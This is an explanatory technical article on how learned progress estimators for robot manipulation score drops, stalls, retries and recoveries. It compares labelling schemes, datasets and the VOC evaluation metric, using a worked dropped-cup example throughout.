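# How learned progress estimators score a robot's recoveries, regrasps and retries

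## What progress estimators do and what counts as a recovery

A progress estimator is a learned model that scores how far a robot has advanced in its task, usually from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (finished). Its inputs are camera images and a description of the task, most often an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". Researchers build these models because a single success-or-failure label at the end of a run gives very little information about which of several hundred actions helped.

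The actions come from a policy, the learned controller that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of the arm and gripper. Developers train a generalist policy on many tasks at once. Most current generalist policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which extend a pretrained model of images and text so that it also outputs motor commands. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task by a policy.

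A run in which everything goes right is fairly easy to score, since progress only goes up. But robots drop things, miss grasps and jam plugs against the rims of sockets, and sometimes they recover. Progress then falls or stands still before it rises again. If the score does not track these changes, a policy that learns from it can receive credit for the drop or no credit for the recovery.

### What goes in and what comes out

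The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the models by their inputs and outputs. The simplest models take a single image. This is quick, but an open gripper above a cup on a table can look the same before the first grasp as after a drop. Other models take a sequence of recent images or compare two images, such as those from before and after an action. The goal description can be a sentence, a picture of the finished task or a whole demonstration.

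The progress estimator in *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), for example, receives the instruction, an image of the start, five recent observations ending with the current one and, if available, an image of the completed task. It returns a probability for each of 101 progress values between 0 and 1. The score is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities.

Progress estimators most commonly output a score for every frame. VLAC, a 2025 model, instead compares two frames and returns a signed number, which is positive if the task moved forward between them. Calculating total progress requires adding these numbers, so their errors add up too. RoboReward learns from grades for whole episodes. Even a correct grade may not help locate a drop within an episode because, as Nie and colleagues point out, a failed run can keep part of its progress, and a successful one can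 contain losses and repairs.

In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, developers add the estimator's output to the reward, typically so that the policy is rewarded when the score rises. They also use scores to choose or weight training data, so that a policy imitates the more productive parts of a recording more strongly. A score can also serve as a monitor while the robot is working, so that an operator or another program can step in if the score stops rising or falls. The effect of a scoring error depends on the use. If the score doesn't reflect that the robot has dropped an object, a monitor will raise no alarm, and a reward may teach the policy to drop things.

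### Regressions, stalls, retries and recoveries

The terms below follow the definitions in *Event2Reward* where it has them.

- A regression is the loss of a task state that the robot had already achieved. In one real-robot run a gripper lifts a banana towards a plate and drops it on the table.
- A stall is a period in which the robot moves or waits but the task does not advance. In another run a fork stayed on the table for 26.4 seconds while the robot made repeated attempts to grasp it. Waiting that the task itself requires (for a coffee machine to finish, say) is not a stall.
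- A retry is a new attempt at a step after a failed one, whether or not the robot had achieved anything before. A robot that pulls a plug back from the edge of a socket and pushes again is retrying.
- A recovery is the restoration of a state that the robot had lost. A soup can slips out of the gripper on the way to a basket, and the robot picks it up again.
- A regrasp is a retry or a recovery that consists of grasping the object again, as when a robot closes its fingers a second time on a ball that it missed.

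Missed grasps are the case most likely to cause confusion. Nie and colleagues count a failed grasp as a regression only if the gripper had already held the object, and they count renewed motion as a recovery only if the lost state comes back. So a robot that misses a cup twice and gets it on the third attempt has stalled and retried, but it hasn't recovered, because it hadn't held the cup before. An accurate score would stay roughly flat through the misses and rise at the successful grasp, whereas after a drop it would have to fall before rising again.

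Much of the literature is looser than this and calls any successful second attempt a recovery. Success also needs a definition. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), an analysis of 12,163 failed actions by AI agents controlling robots, counts a regrasp after a missed grasp as successful only once the object visibly rises with the gripper. It also accepts detours. For example, one agent failed to grasp a ball inside a cup and then picked up the cup instead, which was a good way to prepare for pouring the ball out.

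### A dropped cup as a worked example

Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to put a cup on a shelf. It grasps the cup at 4 seconds, drops it at 8, regrasps it at 14 and shelves it at 20. Suppose its true progress is 0.4 at the grasp, 0.8 just before the drop, 0.2 at 9 seconds with the cup back on the table, 0.4 at the regrasp and 1.0 at the end.

These values are stipulated, since no instrument measures them. Nie and colleagues, who use a very similar cup example, consider it difficult to quantify how much progress remains after such a fall. The ordering is much more certain than the exact numbers, because the right value at 9 seconds must be lower than the value just before the drop.

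The regrasp at 14 seconds recovers only part of the lost progress. It restores the grip on the cup, which brings progress to 0.4, but the robot had reached 0.8 before the drop by carrying the cup most of the way to the shelf. If progress rises evenly from 14 to 20 seconds, it returns to 0.8 at 18 seconds. A strict annotator who requires the full pre-drop state would therefore mark the end of the recovery four seconds after the regrasp.

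An estimator can respond to this run in several ways. The scores below are invented to show the shapes.

| | Just before 8 s | 9 s | 14 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True task state | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Score falls and rebounds | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Score keeps rising | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Score stays flat | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Score falls and does not rebound | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

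A score that falls at the drop and rises again at the regrasp gives a learner what it needs, even if it doesn't match the true values. The score that keeps rising is elapsed time divided by 20, the kind of target many estimators train on. It gives the regrasp a gain of 0.25, which is slightly too much, but it also gives the drop a gain of 0.05. A flat score doesn't register either event, though it would have been correct if the robot had only missed the cup. If the score falls and stays down, the robot loses 0.6 at the drop and gains nothing at the regrasp, so a learner has no reason to prefer picking the cup up over leaving it on the table.

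### How often policies repair their own mistakes

This matters more if robots often recover. Companies that build generalist policies tend to present recovery as something their newest models can do. Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, the announcement of a policy of that name, reports success rates above 99% on several tasks and "a broad range of emergent behaviors to recover in unexpected scenarios". The Robot Report, a trade publication, relays the company's example of a robot whose washer is bumped and ends up badly seated in the gripper. The robot can set the washer down and grasp it again, or use its other hand. This is a regrasp, and there is no particular reason to doubt that it happens. But a success rate doesn't show how often it happens, because a policy that never slips and one that slips in every second run but always repairs the slip would both score 100%.

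The same problem affects the results in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from its own rollouts and from human operators who take over to correct mistakes. In an impressive demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The quantitative measures are success rate and throughput, the number of successful runs per hour. Training on robot experience more than doubled throughput on espresso and on varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Either fewer mistakes or quicker repairs would produce those figures. The espresso test also excludes one kind of recovery by definition. Dropping the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) is a critical mistake, so a run would count as a failure even if the robot picked it up and served the coffee.

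Counting rollouts in large collections could show how often robots succeed after running into trouble. Nie and colleagues started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592. Those from RoboArena, a programme that tests generalist policies on real robots, include 370 successes without incident, 428 successes with at least one stall or recovery, and 7,348 failures. About 54% of these RoboArena successes therefore involved some trouble, compared with 30% of successes across all their sources. Trouble is evidently not rare in rollouts that end in success.

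These figures still do not give a recovery rate, because they count a robot that hesitated for ten seconds together with one that dropped a banana and picked it up. Appendix A.3 of *Event2Reward*, which documents the annotation, does not separate these cases or count regressions or recoveries. It does report that a vision-language model and a human chose the same main category for 87.56% of the RoboArena runs. Elsewhere, *Event2Reward* allots 3.48% of its training queries to regressions with recovery, but that share is a sampling choice and does not measure how often they occur. The paper also kept only runs with usable annotations, so even the 54% describes its collection better than it describes RoboArena.

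In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct measurement in simulation. They ran several policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, and saved the states in which the policies had gone wrong, which gave them 2,178 scenarios without injecting failures or moving objects by hand. They then started six policies from such states and recorded how often each still finished the original task. The table gives the lowest and highest result at each of their four levels, across all policies and task suites. It uses a cup to stand for the many objects in the benchmark.

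| Level | What it would mean for a cup | Task finished after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1: action retry | The gripper missed and the cup stands where it stood | 7.4–56.9% |
| 2: action adaptation | The cup has slid a little and the robot must aim elsewhere | 3.6–41.9% |
| 3: object state recovery | The cup lies on its side and the robot must right it first | 4.2–35.2% |
| 4: environmental recovery | Some other object now blocks the shelf | 0–12.4% |

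Ordinary success rates gave little indication of how poorly the policies recovered. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the six, finished 97.6% of the tasks in LIBERO's "Spatial" suite from a normal start but only 15.6% from failure states. GR00T N1.5 finished 7.4% at level 1 of that suite and 13.2% at level 2, so success does not always fall from one level to the next. Rankings of the policies are somewhat suspect because the results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are identical in seven of sixteen cells, which is odd for two separate models. The scenarios come from failed executions, so they probably leave out mistakes that a policy corrected on its way to success. The true repair rate across all mistakes could be much higher.

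Liu and colleagues also had four human operators record 3,184 recoveries by remote control, and trained two of the policies on them. This raised OpenVLA-OFT from 15.6% to 17.8% on the Spatial failures and GR00T N1.5 from 5.7% to 11.6%, but both policies remained far below their normal performance. Committing to fewer actions before looking at the scene again also helped.

Policies that retry also differ in how well they do it. *MemBodied* (2026) compares two policies on a task in which a robot must find the right orientation for two batteries by testing them. After a failed test, the meter returns to rest, and the current camera image no longer shows what the robot tried. In runs with a failed test, a version of π0 without memory made a median of four further attempts and finished 8 of 20 runs. The policy with memory usually needed one further attempt and finished 20 of 23. Over the whole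 experiment, 25 of the 30 failures by the policy with memory involved a dropped battery. *MEM* (2026) describes a similar contrast for a policy that learned from human corrections. When the policy could remember the failed attempt, it changed its grasp height for a chopstick or tried opening a door in the other direction, but without memory it got stuck on one strategy.

AI agents that control a robot directly, in place of a VLA, also tend to repeat themselves. In *RoboARCade* (2026), 9% to 37% of tries that followed a near miss succeeded and 46% to 67% ended in another near miss, depending on the agent and its interface. The 9% and 37% came from different agents with the same interface, so stronger models may well retry better. *VLCP* (2026) tests a controller that rewrites its own control code during the run. It failed at least one grasp in 55 of 75 pick-and-place episodes and later lifted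 the object in 27.3% of those 55. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), by contrast, trains a hand only for grasping, and in simulation without the arm most of its successes came at the first attempt, with about 12% to 15% needing a retry.

The claim that generalist policies increasingly recover from errors is therefore plausible but poorly measured. Showing an increase would require counting errors and repairs in the same way across successive generations of a policy. The Robot Report gives average success rates of 64% for Generalist AI's previous model and 99% for GEN-1, but that improvement may come mostly from making fewer mistakes.

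### Why a policy may carry on without the cup

Imitation may also work against recovery. Physical Intelligence argues in its post on π*0.6 that a small mistake, such as a missed grasp, leaves the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a failed grasp, a policy may go on to the transport motion without holding the object.

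They offer two possible reasons. In successful demonstrations the pose of the arm is a good guide to the stage of the task, since an arm on its way up to the shelf always has a cup in its gripper. A policy can learn to go by the pose and neglect the evidence of the camera. In their notation, with image $v_t$, arm pose $x_t$ and instruction $\ell$, the trouble arises when the pose resembles one from the transport stage of a demonstration and

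$$\pi(A_{\text{transport}} \mid v_t, x_t, \ell) > \pi(A_{\text{retry}} \mid v_t, x_t, \ell),$$

that is, when the policy gives transport actions a higher probability than retry actions although the gripper is empty. The other reason is scarcity. Uninterrupted successes contain few or no examples of turning back, so a policy might have no good response even if it registered the failure.

Their remedy is to have a controller, rather than the policy, decide when to retry. They split the demonstrations at the moment a force sensor registers a load, and train one policy to approach and grasp and another to transport and place. If the force drops to almost nothing during transport while the gripper is still commanded to hold, the controller switches to a retry policy. This policy starts as a copy of the grasping policy and is trained further, starting from staged failures in which the arm is in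 an early transport pose and the object is back on the table. It receives a reward of 1 if the object stays in the gripper during a test lift and 0 otherwise.

This system raised the success rate of VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, from 69.2% to 87.6% on simulated suction-gripper tasks and from 26.7% to 51.7% on a real robot. When Peng and colleagues switched off only the retries, success in simulation was 76.2%, so retries added 11.4 percentage points. Reusing the grasping policy for retries without extra practice gave 82.4%, so roughly half of that gain came from just making the robot try again.

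This is decent evidence that missed or lost grasps cause many failures and that many of them are easy to repair. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because Peng and colleagues do not count how often an unassisted policy carries on with an empty gripper, and they describe the reliance on arm pose only as a potential cause. The tendency also can't be universal, since the best policies in *LIBERO-RECOVER* completed more than half of the plain retries in some suites, and the π0 without memory in *MemBodied* kept retrying its batteries. But the battery task consists of trial and error, so its demonstrations probably contain retries, which would fit the point about scarcity.

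An estimator trained on the same clean demonstrations could learn the same shortcut. If the robot misses the cup at 4 seconds and carries on, it raises its arm to the shelf on schedule, opens its gripper and withdraws, much as in a successful run. The main sign that the score should not have risen is the cup still on the table.

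## What clean demonstrations teach an estimator about errors

An estimator needs a target score for every training image, and many developers take it from the clock. In a successful demonstration of length $T$, the frame at time $t$ receives the time label

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

The label starts at 0, reaches 0.5 halfway through the run and ends at 1. It requires no human annotation, so developers can apply it to any recording of a successful run. As Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey, it assumes that later states in a successful demonstration are closer to completion than earlier ones. Lee and colleagues used demonstration time this way in 2021.

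### Labels that cannot fall

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train an estimator $R$ on such labels. It receives all frames so far, $o_{1:t}$, and the instruction $z$, and training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2.$$

Another term pushes the score towards zero when the video and the instruction do not match. The demonstrations from the target robot cover only 15 to 20 tasks, with about five runs each. The training data also includes about 356,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection.

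In the 20-second run with the dropped cup, this produces the score that keeps rising, from 8/20 = 0.40 just before the drop to 0.45 one second later and 14/20 = 0.70 at the regrasp. The label cannot fall, because $t$ only increases. A mistake in a successful run and the retry that repairs it therefore both enter the training data as steady progress, here 0.05 per second.

Time labels can also give the same state very different values. The cup is just short of the shelf both at 8 seconds, where the label is 0.40, and at 18 seconds, where it is 0.90. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *SARM*, across demonstrations of T-shirt folding. Some operators take much longer than others to flatten the shirt, so a fully flattened shirt can receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

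RECAP, the training method behind π*0.6, uses a countdown instead. According to *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), RECAP's value function learns from the number of steps that remained until success in the recorded run. Dropping the cup doesn't interrupt the countdown, which is at 12 seconds just before the drop, 11 seconds one second later and 6 seconds at the regrasp. Dividing the countdown by the length of the run and subtracting the result from 1 gives the time label again (1 − 12/20 = 0.40).

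The two targets differ when runs have different lengths. Without the drop, the robot would have shelved the cup after 10 seconds, 4 to grasp it and 6 to carry it. When the cup is just short of the shelf, 2 seconds remain in that clean run, compared with 12 in the run with the drop. A steps-to-success target therefore includes the delay in the labels of frames before the mistake. This is reasonable if those frames contain the cause, such as a poor grip, but it only adds noise if the drop was bad luck.

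*DreamDojo* (2026) describes a model that generates videos of possible robot futures. Its value model uses a shorter countdown, estimating the steps left until the next subtask boundary. A mistake therefore affects the labels of only one subtask, but within that subtask the countdown would still keep decreasing even as the robot dropped an object.

Chen and colleagues also use subtasks. Annotators mark where each subtask starts and ends, and the average share of time that subtask $k$ takes across the dataset, $\bar\alpha_k$, fixes how much progress it is worth. Within a subtask the label rises evenly:

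$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k},$$

where $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the start and end of the subtask and $P_{k-1}$ is the combined share of all earlier subtasks. The table applies this to the cup, on the assumption that grasping takes 40% of a typical run and that the annotator marks only the first grasp.

| | Just before 8 s | 9 s | 14 s | 18 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
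| True progress | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Time label | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Seconds to success | 12 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Subtask label | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Subtask labels make different runs comparable, because a first grasp is labelled 0.4 however long it took. But the labels still rise when the robot drops the object. Chen and colleagues avoid this by having annotators mark serious mistakes, such as a manipulator hitting the table heavily, and training the estimator only on runs without them. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) excluded runs with any labelled mistake. Qin and colleagues keep runs with retries but do not apply time labels to the frames around each retry, because they consider such labels unreliable there.

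### Scoring a drop without having seen one

Excluding mistakes gives cleaner labels, but the estimator then has to score errors it never saw in training. It plausibly can if it scores progress from the current image. In the clean 10-second run, the time labels are 0.4 at the grasp and 0.8 at 8 seconds, which match the true progress assumed in the example. After a drop, the cup stands on the table and the gripper is empty, much as they were 2 seconds into a clean run, when the label was 0.2. The estimator would therefore lower its score from 0.8 to about 0.2 at the drop and raise it to 0.4 at the regrasp.

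A few mislabelled runs do not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the training data consist of nine clean runs and one run with the drop, and the estimator cannot distinguish separate visits to the same state. Training it to minimise squared error then leads it to predict the average label for that state.

- For a cup just short of the shelf, there are nine labels of 0.80 from the clean runs, plus 0.40 and 0.90 from the run with the drop. The average is 0.77.
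- For a cup on the table with the gripper nearby, there are nine labels of 0.20, plus 0.10 from the first approach in the longer run and 0.45 from just after the drop. The average is 0.21.

The learned score would therefore fall from 0.77 to 0.21, even though the labels in the only run with a drop went up. Similarly, the countdown's average time to success would rise from 2.9 to 9.2 seconds. If every run contained the drop, the score would still fall, but by less (from 0.65 to 0.28).

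This averaging occurs only if the estimator's input doesn't distinguish one visit from the other. If the input includes a long enough history to show that the robot has already carried the cup once, the estimator can fit the wrong label of 0.45 exactly. More memory could therefore make an estimator worse at scoring errors if its training labels are based on elapsed time.

*SARM* provides some evidence that an estimator can learn to recognise some failures from clean data. Chen and colleagues trained one version only on runs without serious mistakes or artificial setbacks. When they used it to sort real-robot rollouts of a policy into successes, partial successes and failures, it recognised 9 of the 12 failures.

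The main counterargument is that an error often doesn't look like an earlier stage of the task. The cup may land on its side, roll behind a bowl or break. For a second or two after the drop, the arm is still near the shelf, so the score will stay high if the estimator relies on arm pose, as Peng and colleagues suspect some policies do. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also warn that an estimator trained only on successes may give failures high rewards.

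An estimator that receives a sequence of frames has another shortcut. If it can number the frames, it can predict time labels fairly well without using any visual information about the cup. *ReWiND* and *SARM* therefore give only the first frame an explicit position marker. This removes the easiest way to count frames, but the estimator could still infer elapsed time from how far the arm has moved.

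Clean demonstrations are probably enough to teach an estimator to score a drop in which the cup lands upright and the robot turns back at once. The score is least reliable while the arm carries on without the cup, which is also when a monitor or a learner most needs the score to fall.

### How few recoveries the datasets contain

The obvious remedy is to train on real errors and repairs, but few recordings contain them. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 real-robot episodes with errors marked frame by frame. The robot handles parcels in one task and scans and stores medicine bottles in the other, and every episode ends in success.

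| Task | Who controls the robot | Episodes | Episodes with a mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | Expert human operator | 1,953 | 18 | 0.9% |
| Bottles | Expert human operator | 959 | 66 | 6.9% |
| Bottles | Policy, with human corrections | 244 | 179 | 73.4% |

The marked errors include empty grasps as well as dropped objects, so these episodes contain retries as well as recoveries in the strict sense. The errors take up very little of the recording time. In the parcel data, the 461 error frames last about 15 seconds at 30 frames per second, out of more than seven hours. The bottle data contain 400 errors that last about 12 minutes in total, out of more than eight hours. Wang, Niu and colleagues held out 196 parcel episodes for testing, and only one contained a mistake.

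The 73.4% figure comes from one policy on one task and isn't a general error rate. It also doesn't show that the policy repaired its own mistakes, because an operator stepped in when a correction was needed. Still, it suggests that developers will find far more recoveries by correcting a running policy than by recording more expert demonstrations.

Other sources report similarly low counts. Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-RM*, had 452 expert T-shirt episodes annotated for mistakes and tested their estimator on 24 mistakes, which could have come from at most about 5% of the episodes. Mistakes are also scarce in test data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, describe the standard evaluation suites as containing only expert data. To complement these suites, they assembled a benchmark of 800 suboptimal trajectories with human frame annotations.

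Part of this scarcity comes from curation. Yu and colleagues had 6,473 successful T-shirt demonstrations lasting up to two minutes, of which only 2,427 took a minute or less. They trained their estimator on the 1,950 shortest, leaving out the longer ones, which tend to contain more hesitations and retries. Retries are evidently more common in human operation than in the data estimators learn from.

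Whether wrong labels or missing examples are the bigger problem depends on the source of the demonstrations. Fifteen seconds of mislabelled error in seven hours of parcel handling will hardly affect the estimator, but that is also too little for it to learn what a dropped parcel looks like. Time labels on the corrected bottle runs would be wrong somewhere in most episodes.

### Making setbacks out of successes

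Developers have therefore looked for ways to produce falling scores from successful recordings. *ReWiND* plays part of a video backwards:

1. Choose a random frame $i$ in a successful video of $T$ frames, and keep everything up to that frame with its normal time labels.
2. Append a random number $k$ of the preceding frames in reverse order, from $i-1$ back to $i-k$.
3. Label the reversed frames $(i-1)/T$, $(i-2)/T$ and so on down to $(i-k)/T$.
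4. Discard the rest of the video.

If the clean 10-second cup run plays to 8 seconds and then rewinds to 3, the label rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.3. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who also use a cup as their example, rewind from the moment of the grasp and argue that the result looks like a robot that tried to grasp the cup and then dropped it.

Rewinding introduces no new images, and each reversed frame keeps its original label, so an estimator that takes a single image would learn nothing from it. Estimators that take a sequence learn that a longer video does not always mean a higher score, and that the score should fall when the task returns to an earlier state.

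Chen and colleagues tested this by training *SARM* with and without rewound frames and using each version to sort 36 rollouts of a fine-tuned π0 policy. The table shows how many rollouts each version sorted correctly, along with the result for their implementation of *ReWiND*.

| Estimator | Successes | Partial successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReWiND*, with rewinding | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 27 of 36 |
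| *SARM*, without rewinding | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 30 of 36 |
| *SARM*, with rewinding | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 35 of 36 |

The score summarising these results rises from 0.67 to 0.94 with rewinding, which corresponds to five more rollouts sorted correctly. Rewinding barely changed the mean squared error on unseen human demonstrations, which was 0.009 with it and 0.008 without. *SARM* also did better without rewinding than *ReWiND* did with it, so the subtask labels seem to matter at least as much as rewinding. These comparisons are rough because there were only 36 rollouts. They also concern the outcome of a whole run, so an estimator could sort every run correctly and still miss a drop that the robot repaired.

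*WARP-RM* extends rewinding to the speed of the video. Its estimator does not predict how complete the task is. It receives 32 frames and predicts how far each lies ahead of or behind the first one, in time on the original recording. To create a training example, Yu and colleagues first draw a series of playback speeds $e^{z_k}$, where

$$z_k = \alpha z_{k-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon_k,$$

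with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\sigma = \ln 2$ and random noise $\varepsilon_k$. The choice of $\sigma$ makes a doubling or a halving of the speed a typical deviation, and $\alpha$ makes each speed resemble the one before. They rescale the speeds so that the clip covers a randomly chosen length of recording. Then they insert points at which playback changes direction, one per clip on average, and reverse the direction of the whole clip half of the time.

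If $i_j$ is the original position of the $j$-th selected frame, its label is

$$y_j = \frac{i_j - i_0}{C},$$

where $C$ is 1,395 frames, the 46.5 seconds that a clip covers at normal speed. A clip that runs forwards for 10 seconds of the recording and back for 5 ends with the label 5/46.5, or about 0.11. When scoring a new recording, Yu and colleagues convert the differences between successive predictions into a speed. A value of 1 corresponds to the average pace of the short reference demonstrations, 0 to a stall and negative values to a regression.

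This design has some advantages. The labels are only relative, so it doesn't matter whether a flattened shirt appears after 20 or 60 seconds. Counting frames barely helps the estimator, because the same number of frames can cover very different stretches of the recording in either direction. *ReWiND*'s clips also end after the setback, whereas a *WARP-RM* clip can run backwards and then forwards again, as about 45% do under the published settings. For the cup, such a clip would show the robot putting it down and then picking it up again, which is the closest a clean recording comes to showing a recovery.

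For 23 of the 24 annotated mistakes, all made by human operators, the predicted speed was lower during the mistake than during a productive stretch of the same episode. Eleven of the 24 occurred in episodes that the estimator had trained on, so even the shortest demonstrations weren't entirely clean. The predicted speed was lower in all eleven, even though their training labels marked them as forward movement. That fits the averaging argument above, although reversed playback may also have helped. A lower speed can still be positive, so the score could separate mistakes from productive work quite well while treating most mistakes as slow progress.

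Yu and colleagues also compared label designs by using each to select training data for a policy. In simulation, the policy had to put six bottles in a bin, and every method kept 31.5% of the demonstration data.

| Selection method | Bottles placed per scene |
|---|---|
| Random | 3.77 |
| *ReWiND* | 3.78 |
| *SARM*, with subtask boundaries from the simulator | 4.19 |
| *WARP-RM*, unrelated successive speeds | 4.29 |
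| *WARP-RM*, smoothly changing speeds | 4.53 |

Selecting data with *ReWiND*'s scores worked no better than random selection here. This is fairly strong evidence against time labels with rewinding, at least on this task, but the comparison comes from the team that developed *WARP-RM*. It also measures whether a score picks out actions worth copying, and Yu and colleagues say their check on mistakes does not establish that the selection keeps useful recoveries.

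Stalls are easier to produce artificially. Repeating a frame while holding its label constant simulates a robot that has stopped, and slow playback in *WARP-RM* does something similar. But robots often stall while still moving, as when a gripper reaches for a fork again and again, and repeated frames don't capture that motion.

### What reversed playback leaves out

A grasp played in reverse looks like a careful release. The arm lowers the cup to the table, the fingers open while the cup stands upright, and the gripper withdraws along its approach path. In a real slip, the fingers are usually still closed or closing, and the cup falls while the arm is above the table. The final positions differ too. A rewound video always ends in a state from a successful run, so it never ends with the cup on its side and the gripper above an empty patch of table.

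The label also changes at a different speed. In the rewound 10-second run, it takes six seconds to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, while the actual drop takes less than one second. *WARP-RM* can play the reversal faster, but the reversal still shows the arm and the cup descending together.

Reversed playback therefore resembles an intentional regrasp more than an accident. GEN-1's reported regrasp, in which it sets down a badly held washer and picks it up again, would look much like a *WARP-RM* clip that runs backwards and then forwards. Rewinding from just after a grasp also imitates a failed attempt reasonably well, in which the gripper closes, opens and retreats while the object stays in place.

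Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound sequences are physically implausible, but argue that these should do no harm because they will not occur when the estimator is in use. That seems right, but it does not address slips, which occur in use but are missing from the rewound videos.

Yu and colleagues note that the reversed video in their own method shows a different pattern of motion from a real regression, which runs forwards in time under ordinary physics. They think the two overlap enough to be useful but advise others to check this for each task. In their example of a dropped T-shirt, the predicted speed is strongly negative, which shows that the overlap can be sufficient. The evidence from Robometer, a general-purpose estimator that also trains on rewound runs, is less encouraging. In Qin and colleagues' tests on human demonstrations, it scored the state before a mistake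 above the state at the retry only 8.6% of the time.

### Simulating the physical failure

In a simulator, a robot can actually drop the cup. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) divide a pick-and-place task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturb a particular phase.

| Type of run | What they change | What happens to the progress label |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Planner ignores obstacles | Rises until the impact, then decays |
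| Miss | Grasp target is offset, so the gripper closes on air | Rises until the failed grasp, then decays |
| Fall | Random rotations shake the object loose during transport | Rises until the drop, then decays |
| Jitter | Small random movements at every step | Reduced throughout |
| Recovery | Robot collides, then plans a clear path and finishes | Falls at the collision, then climbs again |

Automatic checks discard runs in which the intended error did not occur. For instance, an offset grasp sometimes catches the object by accident, and without the checks that run would be labeled a miss. In a "fall" run, the object must also stay well above the table during transport, which ensures that the robot held it properly before losing it. The remaining runs supply the images that rewinding does not, including an object dropping away from a raised gripper.

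Adding failures to the training data reduced the average difference between the predicted and labelled scores by 38%, from 0.1312 to 0.0809. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the test data contain the same kinds of simulated failure, labelled by the same rules. Leaving out the failed runs presumably also shrank the training set, since they make up more than half of the full dataset's 26,579 episodes. On real-robot recordings from the DROID dataset, the full model's average error was 0.259, compared with 0.480 or more for competing models. An error of 0.259 could still hide a partial loss of progress.

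The labels for misses in *DenseReward* are also debatable. A missed grasp only stalls progress, but the label decays after it, so an estimator trained on these labels may score a harmless miss as lost progress.

Recoveries are scarce even in this dataset, where Fang and colleagues could choose what to simulate. Of their 12,481 episodes from the Isaac Sim simulator, 2,295 contain falls and 2,603 contain misses, but only 255, about 2%, are recoveries. That share is between those in ReSTEP's two sets of expert demonstrations. The recoveries follow collisions. In the fall runs, the robot does not pick the object up again, and the label decays after the drop. For the cup, those runs would teach an estimator to lower its score at 8 seconds, but would give it no example of a score rising again when the robot regrasps the cup at 14 seconds.

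## How existing estimators score retries in successful runs

The usual test of a progress estimator is value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how well the scores for the frames of a run agree with the order of those frames in time. VOC comes from Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method that prompts a general vision-language model to score shuffled video frames. For a run of $T$ frames with scores $v_1, \dots, v_T$, it is the rank correlation

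$$\text{VOC} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\{\operatorname{rank}(v_t)\}_{t=1}^{T},\ \{t\}_{t=1}^{T}\big).$$

VOC is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before, near 0 if the scores are unrelated to time, and −1 if they fall throughout.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses VOC as one of two accuracy tests for its estimator. The largest version averaged 0.94 to 0.96 on recordings from seven datasets of real robots, simulated robots and human hands, depending on how densely the frames were sampled. GVL averaged 0.12 to 0.20 and VLAC 0.24 to 0.33. The differences are informative because an estimator that can't put a smooth run in order is unlikely to score a retry sensibly. But a high VOC doesn't imply that the estimator handles retries well.

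### Why an accurate score can have a low VOC

The run with the dropped cup shows the problem. The table lists its true progress every two seconds, assuming that progress rises evenly from 0.2 at 9 seconds to 0.4 at the regrasp. Equal values share a rank.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
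| Rank by time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Rank by progress | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11 |

An estimator that gets all eleven values exactly right has a VOC of 0.70, while the time label, which treats the drop as progress, scores 1.00. A developer who chose between estimators by VOC on such runs would pick the one that ignores the drop.

Evaluators can avoid this by calculating VOC only on clean runs, but then it doesn't measure how estimators score retries. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and real robots, found that estimators can track forward progress accurately and still detect regressions poorly.

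Wang, Niu and colleagues point out that VOC can penalise correctly predicted decreases. They propose keeping the rank correlation but replacing the time order with a target that falls during annotated errors and rises again afterwards. If the target were the cup's true progress, the two results would swap, with the accurate score getting 1.00 and the time label 0.70.

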